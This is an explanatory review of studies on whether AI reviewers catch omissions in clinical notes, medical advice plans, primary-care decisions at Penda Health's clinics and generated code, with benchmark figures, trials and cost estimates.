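To find out which part of the method helps, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary reviewer the pipeline's audited list but still asked it for a single overall score. On 131 omissions that no prompt search had used, the reviewer's ranking score was 0.570 without the list and 0.634 with it, where 0.5 is guessing. Separate verdicts on each fact, using a similar list, raised the score to 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. This split is approximate because the 0.634 comes from one run, and the ordinary reviewer's score without the list varied between 0.508 and 0.603 over three runs.

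Extra reasoning did not make up for the lack of separate verdicts. With both the list and a large reasoning budget, the ordinary reviewer reached 0.699, at about three times the cost of the pipeline's checking step.

A single omission barely changes an overall score, because missing one fact from a list of 38 lowers coverage by only 2.6 percentage points. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with omissions averaged 92.9%, so a cut-off could hardly separate them. A cut-off on average coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

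The rule depends on the grades. When the team also flagged notes that lacked a supporting fact, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7% because good notes routinely leave such facts out. For the same reason, a longer list isn't automatically better. A simpler method, modelled on the evaluation library RAGAS, listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

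Fox and colleagues devised the rule after seeing the verdicts on those 131 omissions, so the result may overstate how well it works. The rule caught a slightly higher share, 27.8%, of the other 162 omissions in the benchmark.

### Does the benchmark favour the pipeline?

The team built the benchmark by having a model list the facts in a transcript, then deleting one of those facts from the note. The pipeline uses the same model to list the facts in a transcript, then checks the note for a missing one, so it might do well because it repeats the steps that created the test.

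The RAGAS-style recipe ranked the notes just as well (0.801) with different prompts and a different model writing the list, so the result is unlikely to depend on one model recognising its own facts. This only partly answers the objection, because the benchmark counts something as an omission only if the transcript contains it, which favours any method that starts by listing the transcript's facts.

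The team also asked a physician to review ten of the 35 notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary reviewer disagreed. The physician didn't know which system had given which answer or whether a note had been edited. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, which would happen by chance about twice in 1,000 tries. The ordinary reviewer might have flagged two of the notes for some other fault, but excluding them still leaves agreement with the pipeline on all eight others.

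This is good evidence that the pipeline reads notes correctly, but the physician was Fox, who designed it. Fox was also checking only whether a particular fact was in the note, not whether it needed to be. To judge how much the facts mattered, Fox separately graded ten that had triggered flags. Fox called only one critical at first and six after reading the model's reasons, although by then all ten seemed important enough to belong in the record. The pipeline probably applies the label "critical" somewhat broadly.

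### On notes from real products

The team then ran both methods on the same 261 real notes from its scribe audit that it used to test the best ordinary reviewer.

| Method | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no known fault flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary reviewer | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt, flagging below 10 | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Evolved prompt, flagging below 8 | 32.2% | 5.2% |

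The original cut-offs raised far too many false alarms, because real notes are less thorough than the benchmark's repaired ones. The pipeline marked 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the "false" alarms may be omissions that the audit missed, so the actual false-alarm rates are probably lower.

With a stricter cut-off, the evolved prompt caught slightly more than the ordinary reviewer, with about half the false alarms. Its advantage was much smaller than in the benchmark, and the researchers chose the cut-off using the same notes they report results on. With the original cut-off, the evolved prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% depending on the scribe, so a hospital would need to set its own. The team didn't adjust the pipeline's rule, so nobody knows how well the pipeline would do on real notes at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

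The real notes provide the best answer to the charge of circularity because nobody had deleted facts from them to make a test, although the same team had run the audit. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them it named a fact that matched the one the audit had found missing. A program matched the facts by shared words, and a stricter setting reduced the number of matches to 26.

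### When the fact is still somewhere in the note

Neither method works when the main statement of a fact is missing but the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind in the benchmark. The evolved prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate.

For the pipeline, this follows from checking whether a fact appears anywhere in the note. The checking instructions in a simpler version tell the model to count a fact as present even in "an unexpected section of the note". If the clindamycin allergy is missing from the allergy list but mentioned in the discussion of treatment, the correct answer to "does the note record the allergy?" is still yes.

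Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would turn the question into "does the allergy list include clindamycin?" They haven't tested this. It would require deciding which section each fact belongs in, and doctors don't all organise their notes the same way. It might also raise more false alarms, because it would flag facts that are in an unusual place but often still easy to find.

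### Earlier and parallel methods

Fox and colleagues name MED-OMIT, a 2023 method for medical summaries, as the direct predecessor of their method. MED-OMIT also measured omissions by listing facts and weighting them by importance.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the risk of an incomplete list by using every sentence of the source as an item. GPT-5-mini rates how important each sentence is and how well the summary covers it. The system highlights sentences that seem important but not covered, so the clinician can decide whether to add them.

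The researchers set the two cut-offs together on documents with known omissions. They aimed for 95% confidence that the system would highlight at least 85% of a document's omissions on average. GPT-5 had labelled those omissions with the help of a human-written summary, so the guarantee depends on how accurate its labels are. On consultation notes, GPT-5 agreed with clinicians slightly less than the clinicians agreed with each other (F1 of 0.66 against 0.72).

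This method finds far more omissions than Fox and colleagues' detectors, but it gives the clinician much more to read. On consultations, it highlighted 89% of the labelled omissions and 29% of all sentences. A typical transcript had 52 sentences, so a clinician would see about 15 highlighted, about five of which would be omissions. On three sets of longer documents, it highlighted 62% to 72% of the source. In one of those sets, GPT-5 had labelled 61% of the sentences as omissions, more than the summaries could have included, since they were only about a tenth as long as the records.

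In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians, the share of omissions covered during the review rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the system's help, and the reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, so they seem to have passed over some of what the system highlighted.

### When a plain lookup is enough

Sometimes the list already exists. If a hospital's records include a patient's allergies, a program can check the note for each one. No model is needed to work out what belongs on the list, though the program would have to recognise brand names and phrases such as "no longer allergic".

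*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a different task, noticing when an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. It compared AI reviewers with a program that looked up each standard, using 48 replaced internet standards and the publisher's own record of replacements. With the correct record, four AI reviewers each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The program caught all 48, so the reviewers added nothing on this point.

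The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so those 24 standards still appeared to be in force. The reviewers could also see the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations the reviewers caught.

| Reviewer | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Texts, incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
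| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

A lookup in the incomplete record would catch none of these, and two of the reviewers did little or no better after seeing it. They deferred to a record instead of to an author. The true wording "no replacement recorded" didn't solve the problem, since Gemini caught six with it and Gemma still caught none.

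Warning the reviewers that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three of them, but it also brought back their false alarms. With the record alone, GPT-5.5 didn't wrongly call any of the 48 current standards outdated. After the warning, it wrongly called eight of them outdated, the same number as without any record.

An outdated citation is an error of commission, so this is indirect evidence about omissions. But the list in enumerate-then-check plays the same role as the record. If the list leaves out the allergy, the checking step can't find the gap, and a reviewer who trusts the list may stop looking for anything else.

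It may be safer to run the lookup separately, give the reviewer only the texts, and combine their findings. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, but the results can be worked out from their counts. With Gemma as the reviewer, the combined findings would have included 37 of the 48 outdated citations, compared with 29 when Gemma saw the record with the warning, but false alarms on current standards would have risen from one to six. For each of the other three reviewers, the combined findings would have included either as many outdated citations as the reviewer found with the warning or one more.

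### When no document supplies the list

A transcript limits what a note can be expected to contain, but nothing similarly limits a treatment plan or an answer to a patient's question. The model has to write the list from what it learned in training, and it may leave out the same item that is missing from the draft.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chatbot answers to medical questions. In one of its methods, a model wrote a checklist for each question and then marked whether the answer met each item. The paper compared the results with clinicians' judgments of 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, 34% of which were incomplete.

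AUC is the chance that a reviewer rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing scores 0.5. The three models tested had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51 when they used checklists they had written themselves. GPT-5 Mini flagged all of the incomplete answers, but only 34% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged nearly all of the complete answers too.

The models scored much higher (0.85 to 0.93) on a second collection, HealthBench, where physicians had written the checklists. DeLucia and colleagues rightly set this result aside, because GPT-4.1 had produced the reference verdicts by marking the same answers against the same checklists. The result still shows that different models mark answers similarly when given the same checklist, which suggests that writing the checklist was the harder part.

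Even when a clinician and a model both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen. The model instead flagged missing general safety advice and the lack of any mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia, though those additions might also be useful.

None of the three models was among the strongest available, and they wrote their checklists after seeing only two examples from similar questions. Stronger models might write better lists. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the method works as well without a source document.

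### What several models could add

The pipeline already divides the work between two developers' models, but only one of them writes the list. An ensemble could have several models write separate lists, then merge them before checking the draft. Fox and colleagues did not test this.

A rough formula shows where it might help. If L is the chance that a missing item is on the list and C is the chance that the later steps flag it once it is there, then

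detection = L × C.

With a transcript, L is already high. The extraction method missed almost none of the facts on human-written lists, yet the pipeline flagged only a quarter of the notes with omissions. Most of its misses must therefore come from later steps, so merging lists would prevent few of them. The RAGAS-style recipe ranked the notes about as well with 62 facts as the pipeline did with 39, which also suggests that longer lists would help little.

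With a transcript, extra models may be more useful for deciding which facts matter than for checking the draft. When two successive models from one family graded facts without a rubric, they agreed little more than by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance). Two models from different families reached 0.66 with a rubric. Replacing only the checking model, GPT-5.4, with Gemini 3.1 Pro made little difference. The pipeline caught 29 of 131 omissions instead of 27, with the same single false alarm.

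Combining the pipeline with the evolved prompt also looks promising. The evolved prompt caught at least one omission in 77 of the 112 consultations, and adding the pipeline raised that to 84. The combined false-alarm rate would be between 6.3% and 8.9%, depending on whether the two methods flagged the same complete notes.

On open tasks, L may be much lower, and merging lists could help a lot. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of listing a necessary test, and the later steps flag 80% of the listed items that are missing from the draft. One list would then lead to detecting 40% of missing tests. With three independent lists, at least one would include the test 87.5% of the time, raising detection to 70%. The gain would be smaller if the models tend to forget the same tests.

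The merged list would also include every unnecessary test that any model suggested. The checking step can't remove these, because it would correctly report that they are absent from the draft. Someone has to judge whether the patient needs each test, and there is no transcript to check against. Wu and colleagues needed physicians to do this for thousands of suggested actions when they built their answer key for medical advice. For common problems such as an uncomplicated urinary infection, a hospital could reduce this work by having physicians approve one merged list and then using it to check many drafts.

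## Evidence from medical advice

Wu and colleagues test AI medical advice the same way, by checking drafts against a merged list of actions that physicians have approved. They published versions of their benchmark, NOHARM, in December 2025 and July 2026, with different results on how much a team of models helps.

### How NOHARM scores an omission

The team started with 16,399 questions that primary care physicians had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care, and narrowed them to 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Because the questions are real, they often lack details, as a physician's question to a chatbot would. The answer key contains 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

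The ratings also determine how much an omission counts. A score of 8 or 9 means leaving the action out would do the patient at least moderate harm. In the December version, an omission counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way, and any disagreement lowers it to a milder level.

That version's main score, called Safety, charges 1 point for a mild error, 5 for a moderate one and 25 for a severe one, up to a limit of 25 points per case:

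safety = 1 − min(25, mild + 5 × moderate + 25 × severe) / 25,

where each word stands for the number of errors of that kind. Suppose a plan for the urinary infection leaves out the urine test, which the raters consider a moderate omission, and the advice on when to come back, which they consider a mild one. The plan scores 1 − 6/25, or 76%. A single severe omission brings the score to zero, and so do five. A reviewer that restored four of five severe omissions would therefore get no credit for that case.

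A second measure, Completeness, is the share of cases in which the plan includes every action rated above 7. The best single system scored 67.1% and the worst 28.2%. This measure is also strict, because if a plan needs five such actions and a model includes each of them 92% of the time, only about 66% of its plans will be complete.

### Advice that could do serious harm

In the 2026 version, advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Recommending nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice. According to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), the 2.9% rate was for LiSA, the company's own product, which searches medical references before it answers. All these figures are physicians' judgments of what could happen, since no patient received the advice.

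The test itself partly explains why so many of the severe errors were omissions. In the December version, omissions accounted for 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but also for 63.9% of those made by a program that picked actions at random. The models did lean towards leaving things out, but only by about 13 percentage points more than chance.

The number of possible severe omissions is also small. The program that recommended nothing made 29 severe errors in the December version. Because it left out every necessary action, 29 is roughly the number of severe omissions possible across the 100 cases. Wu and colleagues ran each single model ten times with each of two prompts, which makes its average more reliable but doesn't add new actions that it could omit.

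Choosing one strong model by reputation is hard. Neither the general AI benchmarks that the team checked nor a medical knowledge test predicted Completeness. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest leading model at the time, scored lowest on Completeness among the single models not made by OpenAI.

Caution explains some of this. The researchers also measured Restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. Across 176 single models and teams, those with more Restraint tended to have less Completeness (correlation −0.69). Safety was highest at moderate levels of Restraint. Changing the prompt to get more recommendations raised the Safety of GPT-5, a restrained model, but lowered the Safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended freely.

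### The December result: teams 8 points safer

The December version tested chains of two or three models, in which the later models were told to remove harm. The five best three-model chains averaged 8.0 points higher on Safety than the five best single models, and 4.9 points higher than the five best two-model chains.

Part of that lead may come from choosing the best performers from a larger group, because the team tested 31 single models and more than 140 pairs and trios. If 30 single models and 70 trios had the same average ability and their scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best five trios would still beat the best five single models by about two points. The extra passes could explain more of the lead, since the single models had only one attempt and were not told to look for harm in a finished plan.

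Wu and colleagues compared three-model teams with each other to separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of extra passes. They gave each team a diversity score, the average of its number of different models and its number of different companies. Going from three copies of one model to three models from three companies raised Safety by about 10 points. Completeness, which counts only omissions, rose by about 5 points, with an uncertainty range from almost nothing to 9.

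This comparison is fairer, but it uses averages. Teams made of three copies of a weak model lower the average for uniform teams, even though nobody would choose such a team. A mixed team could therefore beat that average and still do worse than three copies of the best model.

The best team in the December version had Llama 4 Scout write the plan, Gemini 2.5 Pro revise it and LiSA finish it. Scout had the lowest Restraint of any single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Safety and LiSA had the highest Completeness. Following a generous first draft with two strong reviewers may work well, but one team is too little evidence to separate the effect of the order from the effect of including LiSA.

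### The 2026 result: the last reviewer matters most

In the 2026 version, which used stronger models, adding a reviewer did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong final reviewer. The table compares the two versions.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | Safety, with a limit on harm per case | F1, weighted by severity |
| Cases with potential for severe harm | 9% to 22% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
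| The same, if nothing is recommended | 29% | 37% |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | over 80% |
| Arrangements | Serial chains | Self-review, serial chains and parallel ensembles |
| Comparison | Best trios against best single models | Review of another developer's model against self-review |
| Difference | 8.0 points | 2.6 points |

The two versions have the same number of cases, actions and ratings, yet the rate for recommending nothing rose from 29% to 37%. The scoring or the way the team used the cases must have changed, so the systems' rates aren't directly comparable either. The one addition AMBOSS mentions is 1,000 modified versions of the cases, which test whether a system gives consistent advice when someone presents the same problem differently.

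The two results on teaming are compatible because they measure different things. The 8.0 points include the effects of extra passes, stronger members and picking winners, as well as any effect of mixing. The 2.6 points come from a comparison that held team size and the final reviewer fixed, so they are much closer to the effect of mixing alone. The scores differ, so one number can't be subtracted from the other, but mixing developers probably accounted for less than half of the December gain.

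Better drafts also leave reviewers less to fix. If 22 of 100 drafts could cause severe harm, a perfect reviewer can fix all 22. If only three could, the reviewer can fix at most three, and each revision of the other 97 could introduce a new error.

The 2026 version suggests that a buyer should first look for the strongest available final reviewer. If two are about equally good and cost the same, the one from a different developer than the drafting model is the better choice. However, the 2.6 points include both omissions and errors of commission, so they don't show how many missing actions the second developer's model supplied.

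### Weak points in the answer key

Four of the eight language models that proposed the actions on NOHARM's answer key came from OpenAI. If all eight missed an action, every system in the test can probably omit it without penalty. Models from different developers tend to miss the same things, so the actions missing from the key are most likely the ones a mixed team would also miss, which makes teams look more complete than they are. Systems also get no credit for proposing an action that none of the eight did.

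Another weakness is that the grader counts an implied action as omitted. Suppose a plan includes adjusting the antibiotic when the urine culture comes back, but doesn't mention ordering the culture. The plan loses marks, even though any physician would understand that someone has to order it. A second model that adds "order a urine culture" then appears to have caught an omission when it has only made the plan more explicit. Some of the gain from review could come from such additions, whether a model reviews its own plan or one from another developer's model.

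The raters also considered only harm to the patient, not cost. A needless but harmless test counts as neither kind of error, so a team could raise its score by recommending more. The December version partly eases this concern. Its more diverse teams scored slightly higher on Restraint as well as Completeness, so they were not just adding debatable tests.

Changing the prompt is a simpler alternative to using a team of models. In the 2026 version, adding one sentence that asked for completeness also improved the general-purpose models. A fair test of a second reviewer would give the first model the same request, then measure what the reviewer adds. Otherwise the reviewer may get credit for items that the first model would have included if asked.

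Among systems working alone, clinical systems that retrieve references did best. This complicates the case for mixing models, since looking up a guideline may supply the missing urine test more reliably than asking a second model. It also fits the evidence from clinical notes, where reviewers did better with a list of what should be there. But the systems compared were finished products that also differ in their models and instructions, so retrieval may not explain the whole lead.

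### When AI judges pass an inadequate answer

In NOHARM, the reviewer rewrites the plan. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examines the simpler task of judging whether an answer is acceptable. In its open-ended items, the second half of the user's last message is missing, and a good answer points out the gap or asks a question. One inadequate answer gave a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression without mentioning that important clinical information might be missing.

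A panel of the author and two clinicians judged 23 of 50 sampled answers inappropriate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each caught seven of the 23 (30%). Of the 27 acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 wrongly faulted one and Opus three. Even if the two had caught entirely different inappropriate answers, combining their flags would have found 14 and missed nine. If they caught the same seven, the second judge added only false alarms.

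The rates are rough because the author helped set the reference verdicts and treats this comparison as secondary. Still, they suggest that two recent models from different developers can both be lenient about the same kind of gap.

### One model playing a panel of doctors

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows how much a team can gain without mixing different models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short summary of each case. A second model holds the full case and reveals other findings only when the system specifically requests them, so an omitted question can leave the decisive finding hidden. The score covers diagnostic accuracy and the cost of visits and tests.

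Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, has one language model play several doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs*, MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy with OpenAI's o3 model, at an average cost of $2,397 per case. On its own, o3 reached 78.6% at $7,850 per case.

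The difference in accuracy is about four of the 304 cases, which could easily be chance. The main result is the saving of almost 70%, which comes from ordering fewer or cheaper tests. The panel mostly avoided unnecessary actions without missing more diagnoses. The dollar figures cover the price of simulated medical care but not the cost of running the model, which would be higher for a panel of several roles.

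### Good suggestions that physicians left out

In all these tests, a reviewer's finding goes straight into the final answer. In a clinic, a person decides what to do with it.

Physicians also leave things out that a model could supply. In the December version of NOHARM, ten internists worked on 30 of the cases using web searches and medical references but no AI. The average model scored 15.6 points higher than they did on Completeness.

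In Wu and colleagues' randomised study for the 2026 version, the 101 physicians wrote plans both with and without GPT-5.4. The model's help improved the plans, but the physicians left out so many of its good suggestions that they lost much of the benefit at the last step.

An omission is therefore repaired only if the reviewer names it and someone acts on it:

share repaired = detection rate × share acted on.

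Suppose a reviewer identifies 60 of 100 omissions and physicians act on half of its findings, repairing 30. They would repair 35 if the reviewer identified 70 omissions, and 42 if they acted on 70% of the original findings. An ensemble could identify more omissions than one reviewer and still lead to fewer repairs, if physicians paid less attention to each item in a longer list. The study used one model, so it didn't test this.

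Some of the physicians' choices may have been reasonable. The raters ignored cost, but a physician might skip a marginally useful test because it is expensive or the patient wouldn't want it. AMBOSS interprets the result as clinicians ignoring valuable advice and calls for training in using AI. It sells such a tool, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

### AI Consult: a model that checks clinicians

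The largest tests in real care are of AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. The model reviews a clinician's work rather than another model's, so the results provide little evidence about whether one model finds another's omissions. They do show what happens to a reviewer's findings in a busy clinic.

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. When a clinical officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion in under three seconds on average. Green means no concerns. Yellow rings a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, but they don't have to follow the suggestion.

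In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting toddler whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult raised a red alert because the diagnosis omitted the anaemia, and the clinician added it. This omission was comparatively easy to find because the evidence was already in the record. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer in Nairobi credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she "would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect.

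*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the AI group during the main part of the study, and how often they found errors when the tool's last signal was red or green. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded these signals but didn't show them.

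| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI Consult | Error rate after a final red | Error rate after a final green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 33.3% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 46.2% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 68.1% | 33.6% |

A red signal was a good warning of errors in diagnosis and treatment, but the colour did not help predict errors in the choice of tests. Physicians found such test errors in about three visits in ten, whichever colour the tool had shown last. As sceptics of AI review would expect, a green signal therefore gave no reassurance that the clinician had ordered every necessary test.

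The study also separates omissions from commissions, which few clinical studies do. The share of visits with a missing test fell from 36.5% to 32.9%, a drop of about one visit in 28. The share with an unjustified test rose from 13.9% to 15.8%, though that increase could be due to chance. The tool reduced omissions, but most of the visits that would have lacked a test still did. Clinicians with the tool also left out key parts of the history, advice to the patient and plans for follow-up less often.

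These gains may be slightly overstated. The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement in history-taking may come from writing down questions that other clinicians asked but didn't record. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on which visits had errors (kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

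### How many alerts a clinician will put up with

In early testing, AI Consult raised red alerts for missing parts of the patient's history. Korom and colleagues describe these alerts as "not unreasonable", but acting on all of them would have changed too much about how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold for these alerts. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because later decisions depend on them.

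Responses were still a considerable burden for clinicians in the AI group, who received 155,450 over 20,589 visits, or between seven and eight per visit, although many were green. At the start of the study, 45% of their visits had a red first response from the tool in at least one category. By the end this had fallen to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group, so clinicians with access to the tool's responses seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before it pointed them out.

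Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other. With one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits, that is about 48 extra minutes per error avoided, if we attribute all the added time to preventing treatment errors and none to the other improvements.

Alerts had little effect until clinicians acted on them. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though one group couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower in the AI group in the first month, which could be chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards.

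Penda's 12 reports of harm or near harm to patients during the study show where a reviewer can fail. In three from the AI group, the tool gave advice that could have helped, but the clinician didn't see it or didn't follow it. One of these patients, an infant with low oxygen, died. In three others, the tool missed the problem, which in one case was a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In another three, from both groups, the record lacked necessary details or the patient left before care was complete, so no reviewer or ensemble of reviewers could have helped.

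### A randomised trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians worked with AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

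Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. Per 1,000 patients, the tool may have prevented as many as 13 failures or caused as many as one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

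Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher. But clinicians in the two groups took specific necessary actions at similar rates. Among patients whom clinicians had identified as at risk of diabetes, 5.8% in the control group and 5.1% in the AI group had a diabetes test. Among eligible young children, clinicians diagnosed malnutrition in 36% of the control group and 38% of the AI group. Neither difference was statistically significant. These counts come closer to measuring omissions than the ratings do, and they suggest that the tool did little to reduce some very common omissions.

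The trial may understate what the tool can do. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues also added no incentives to follow the tool's advice, whereas Penda did in the earlier study.

Uptake was indeed low. In the 1,000 red alerts the experts examined, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. In 72% of cases, they thought the clinician's decision about the advice was unjustified. Clinicians had good reason to give such a precise reviewer more attention. But the experts looked only at alerts the tool had raised, so the figures don't show how many omissions it missed.

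### What the review cost

Running the model cost $0.04 per patient in the trial, or $40 per 1,000. If the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the trial's central estimate, preventing each one cost $8 in model fees. The results are also consistent with the tool preventing none. Agweyu and colleagues also found that patients in the AI group spent $0.15 less on antibiotics, which is more than the model fee, although they hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

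Clinicians' time is a bigger cost, but the two studies differ on whether the tool lengthens visits. In the earlier study, visits were 3.4 minutes longer with the tool. That extra time would cost more than the model if clinicians earned more than about 70 cents an hour. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. These figures exclude the cost of the software that connects the model to the records and of the coaching that persuaded clinicians to use it.

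At four cents a patient, a second or third model would add very little to Penda's fees. But each would raise more alerts, and clinicians in the trial fully followed fewer than one in five of the red alerts that the experts examined.

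## Evidence from code review and test writing

Code has one advantage over a clinical note or a treatment plan, which is that anyone can run it and see what happens.

An omission in code can be an unhandled case, a missing permission check, an unimplemented requirement or an unwritten test. Suppose a function deletes inactive customer accounts. If it can't handle an account with no recorded login date, it may crash the first time it processes one, and a developer will find out. If it never checks who is running it, it will still work correctly for administrators. The gap would show only when someone without permission ran the function, and a developer who forgot the check has probably forgotten to test for it too.

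A forgotten requirement, such as emailing customers before deleting their accounts, may not cause a visible failure in ordinary use. A missing test doesn't make a program fail either. A coverage tool can list the lines that no test runs, but it can't list lines that nobody wrote. Reviewers are therefore most useful for omissions that don't cause a visible failure in ordinary use.

### Programs that pass their visible tests

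*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested AI reviewers on programs that had already passed some tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to 540 short Python problems, with access to some of each problem's tests but not to a larger hidden set. Dong classed the 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones as defective, and compared them with 150 that passed both.

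One reading by the main reviewer, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Together, eight readings flagged 30.0% of them, along with 16.0% of the correct programs. If the readings had been independent, they would have flagged about 60% of the defective programs, so the repeated readings mostly missed the same faults. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points.

Combining 20 readings from three models raised detection to 48.2% and false alarms to 36.0%, about 18 and 20 points higher than with the eight readings. Adding a single instruction, to "find what the visible tests do not cover", did better, raising detection by 30.9 points and false alarms by 20.7. With four readings each, the stronger model GPT-6 Astra had a detection rate 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra's, at about the same false-alarm rate.

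Some faults were missed because the reviewer considered them minor. Eight readings by Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged under 4% of the defective programs when Dong counted only findings serious enough to block the code. Counting every finding raised this to 59.1%, with 34.0% false alarms. Not all of the minor findings will have identified the real fault, but a team that reads only the serious ones would miss those that did.

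In other cases the omission was in the problem description. The first three models missed 57 of the defective programs on every reading. Two AI raters judged that the descriptions for 44 of these didn't fully specify what the hidden tests expected. Another reviewer can't recover a requirement missing from the description, though it could ask about it. The count of 44 is rough because one of the raters was the AI agent that ran the study.

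### Missing code compared with faulty code

Few code benchmarks separate omissions from other faults. Song separated them in the experiment with planted faults, only some of which were in code. The table shows how often each reviewer found each kind of fault.

| Planted fault | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
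| Internal contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Missing handling of context | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Missing function | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

The last three rows all involve something missing, and every reviewer did worse on them than on the first two. The pattern resembles the one in clinical notes, although Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

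GPT-5.4's overall F1 was about the same whether it saw the user's original request (32.3%) or not (32.1%). The best choice of reviewer seemed to depend on the material. When both reviewers had the same instructions and neither saw the request, a fresh session of Claude, which had written the code, scored 40.7% on code, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%.

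An unclear task can make a reviewer report omissions that don't exist. In another of Dong's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed code for single steps of larger scientific problems. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because one step didn't solve the entire problem. When Dong named the step as the task, false alarms fell to 36.0%, but detection also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

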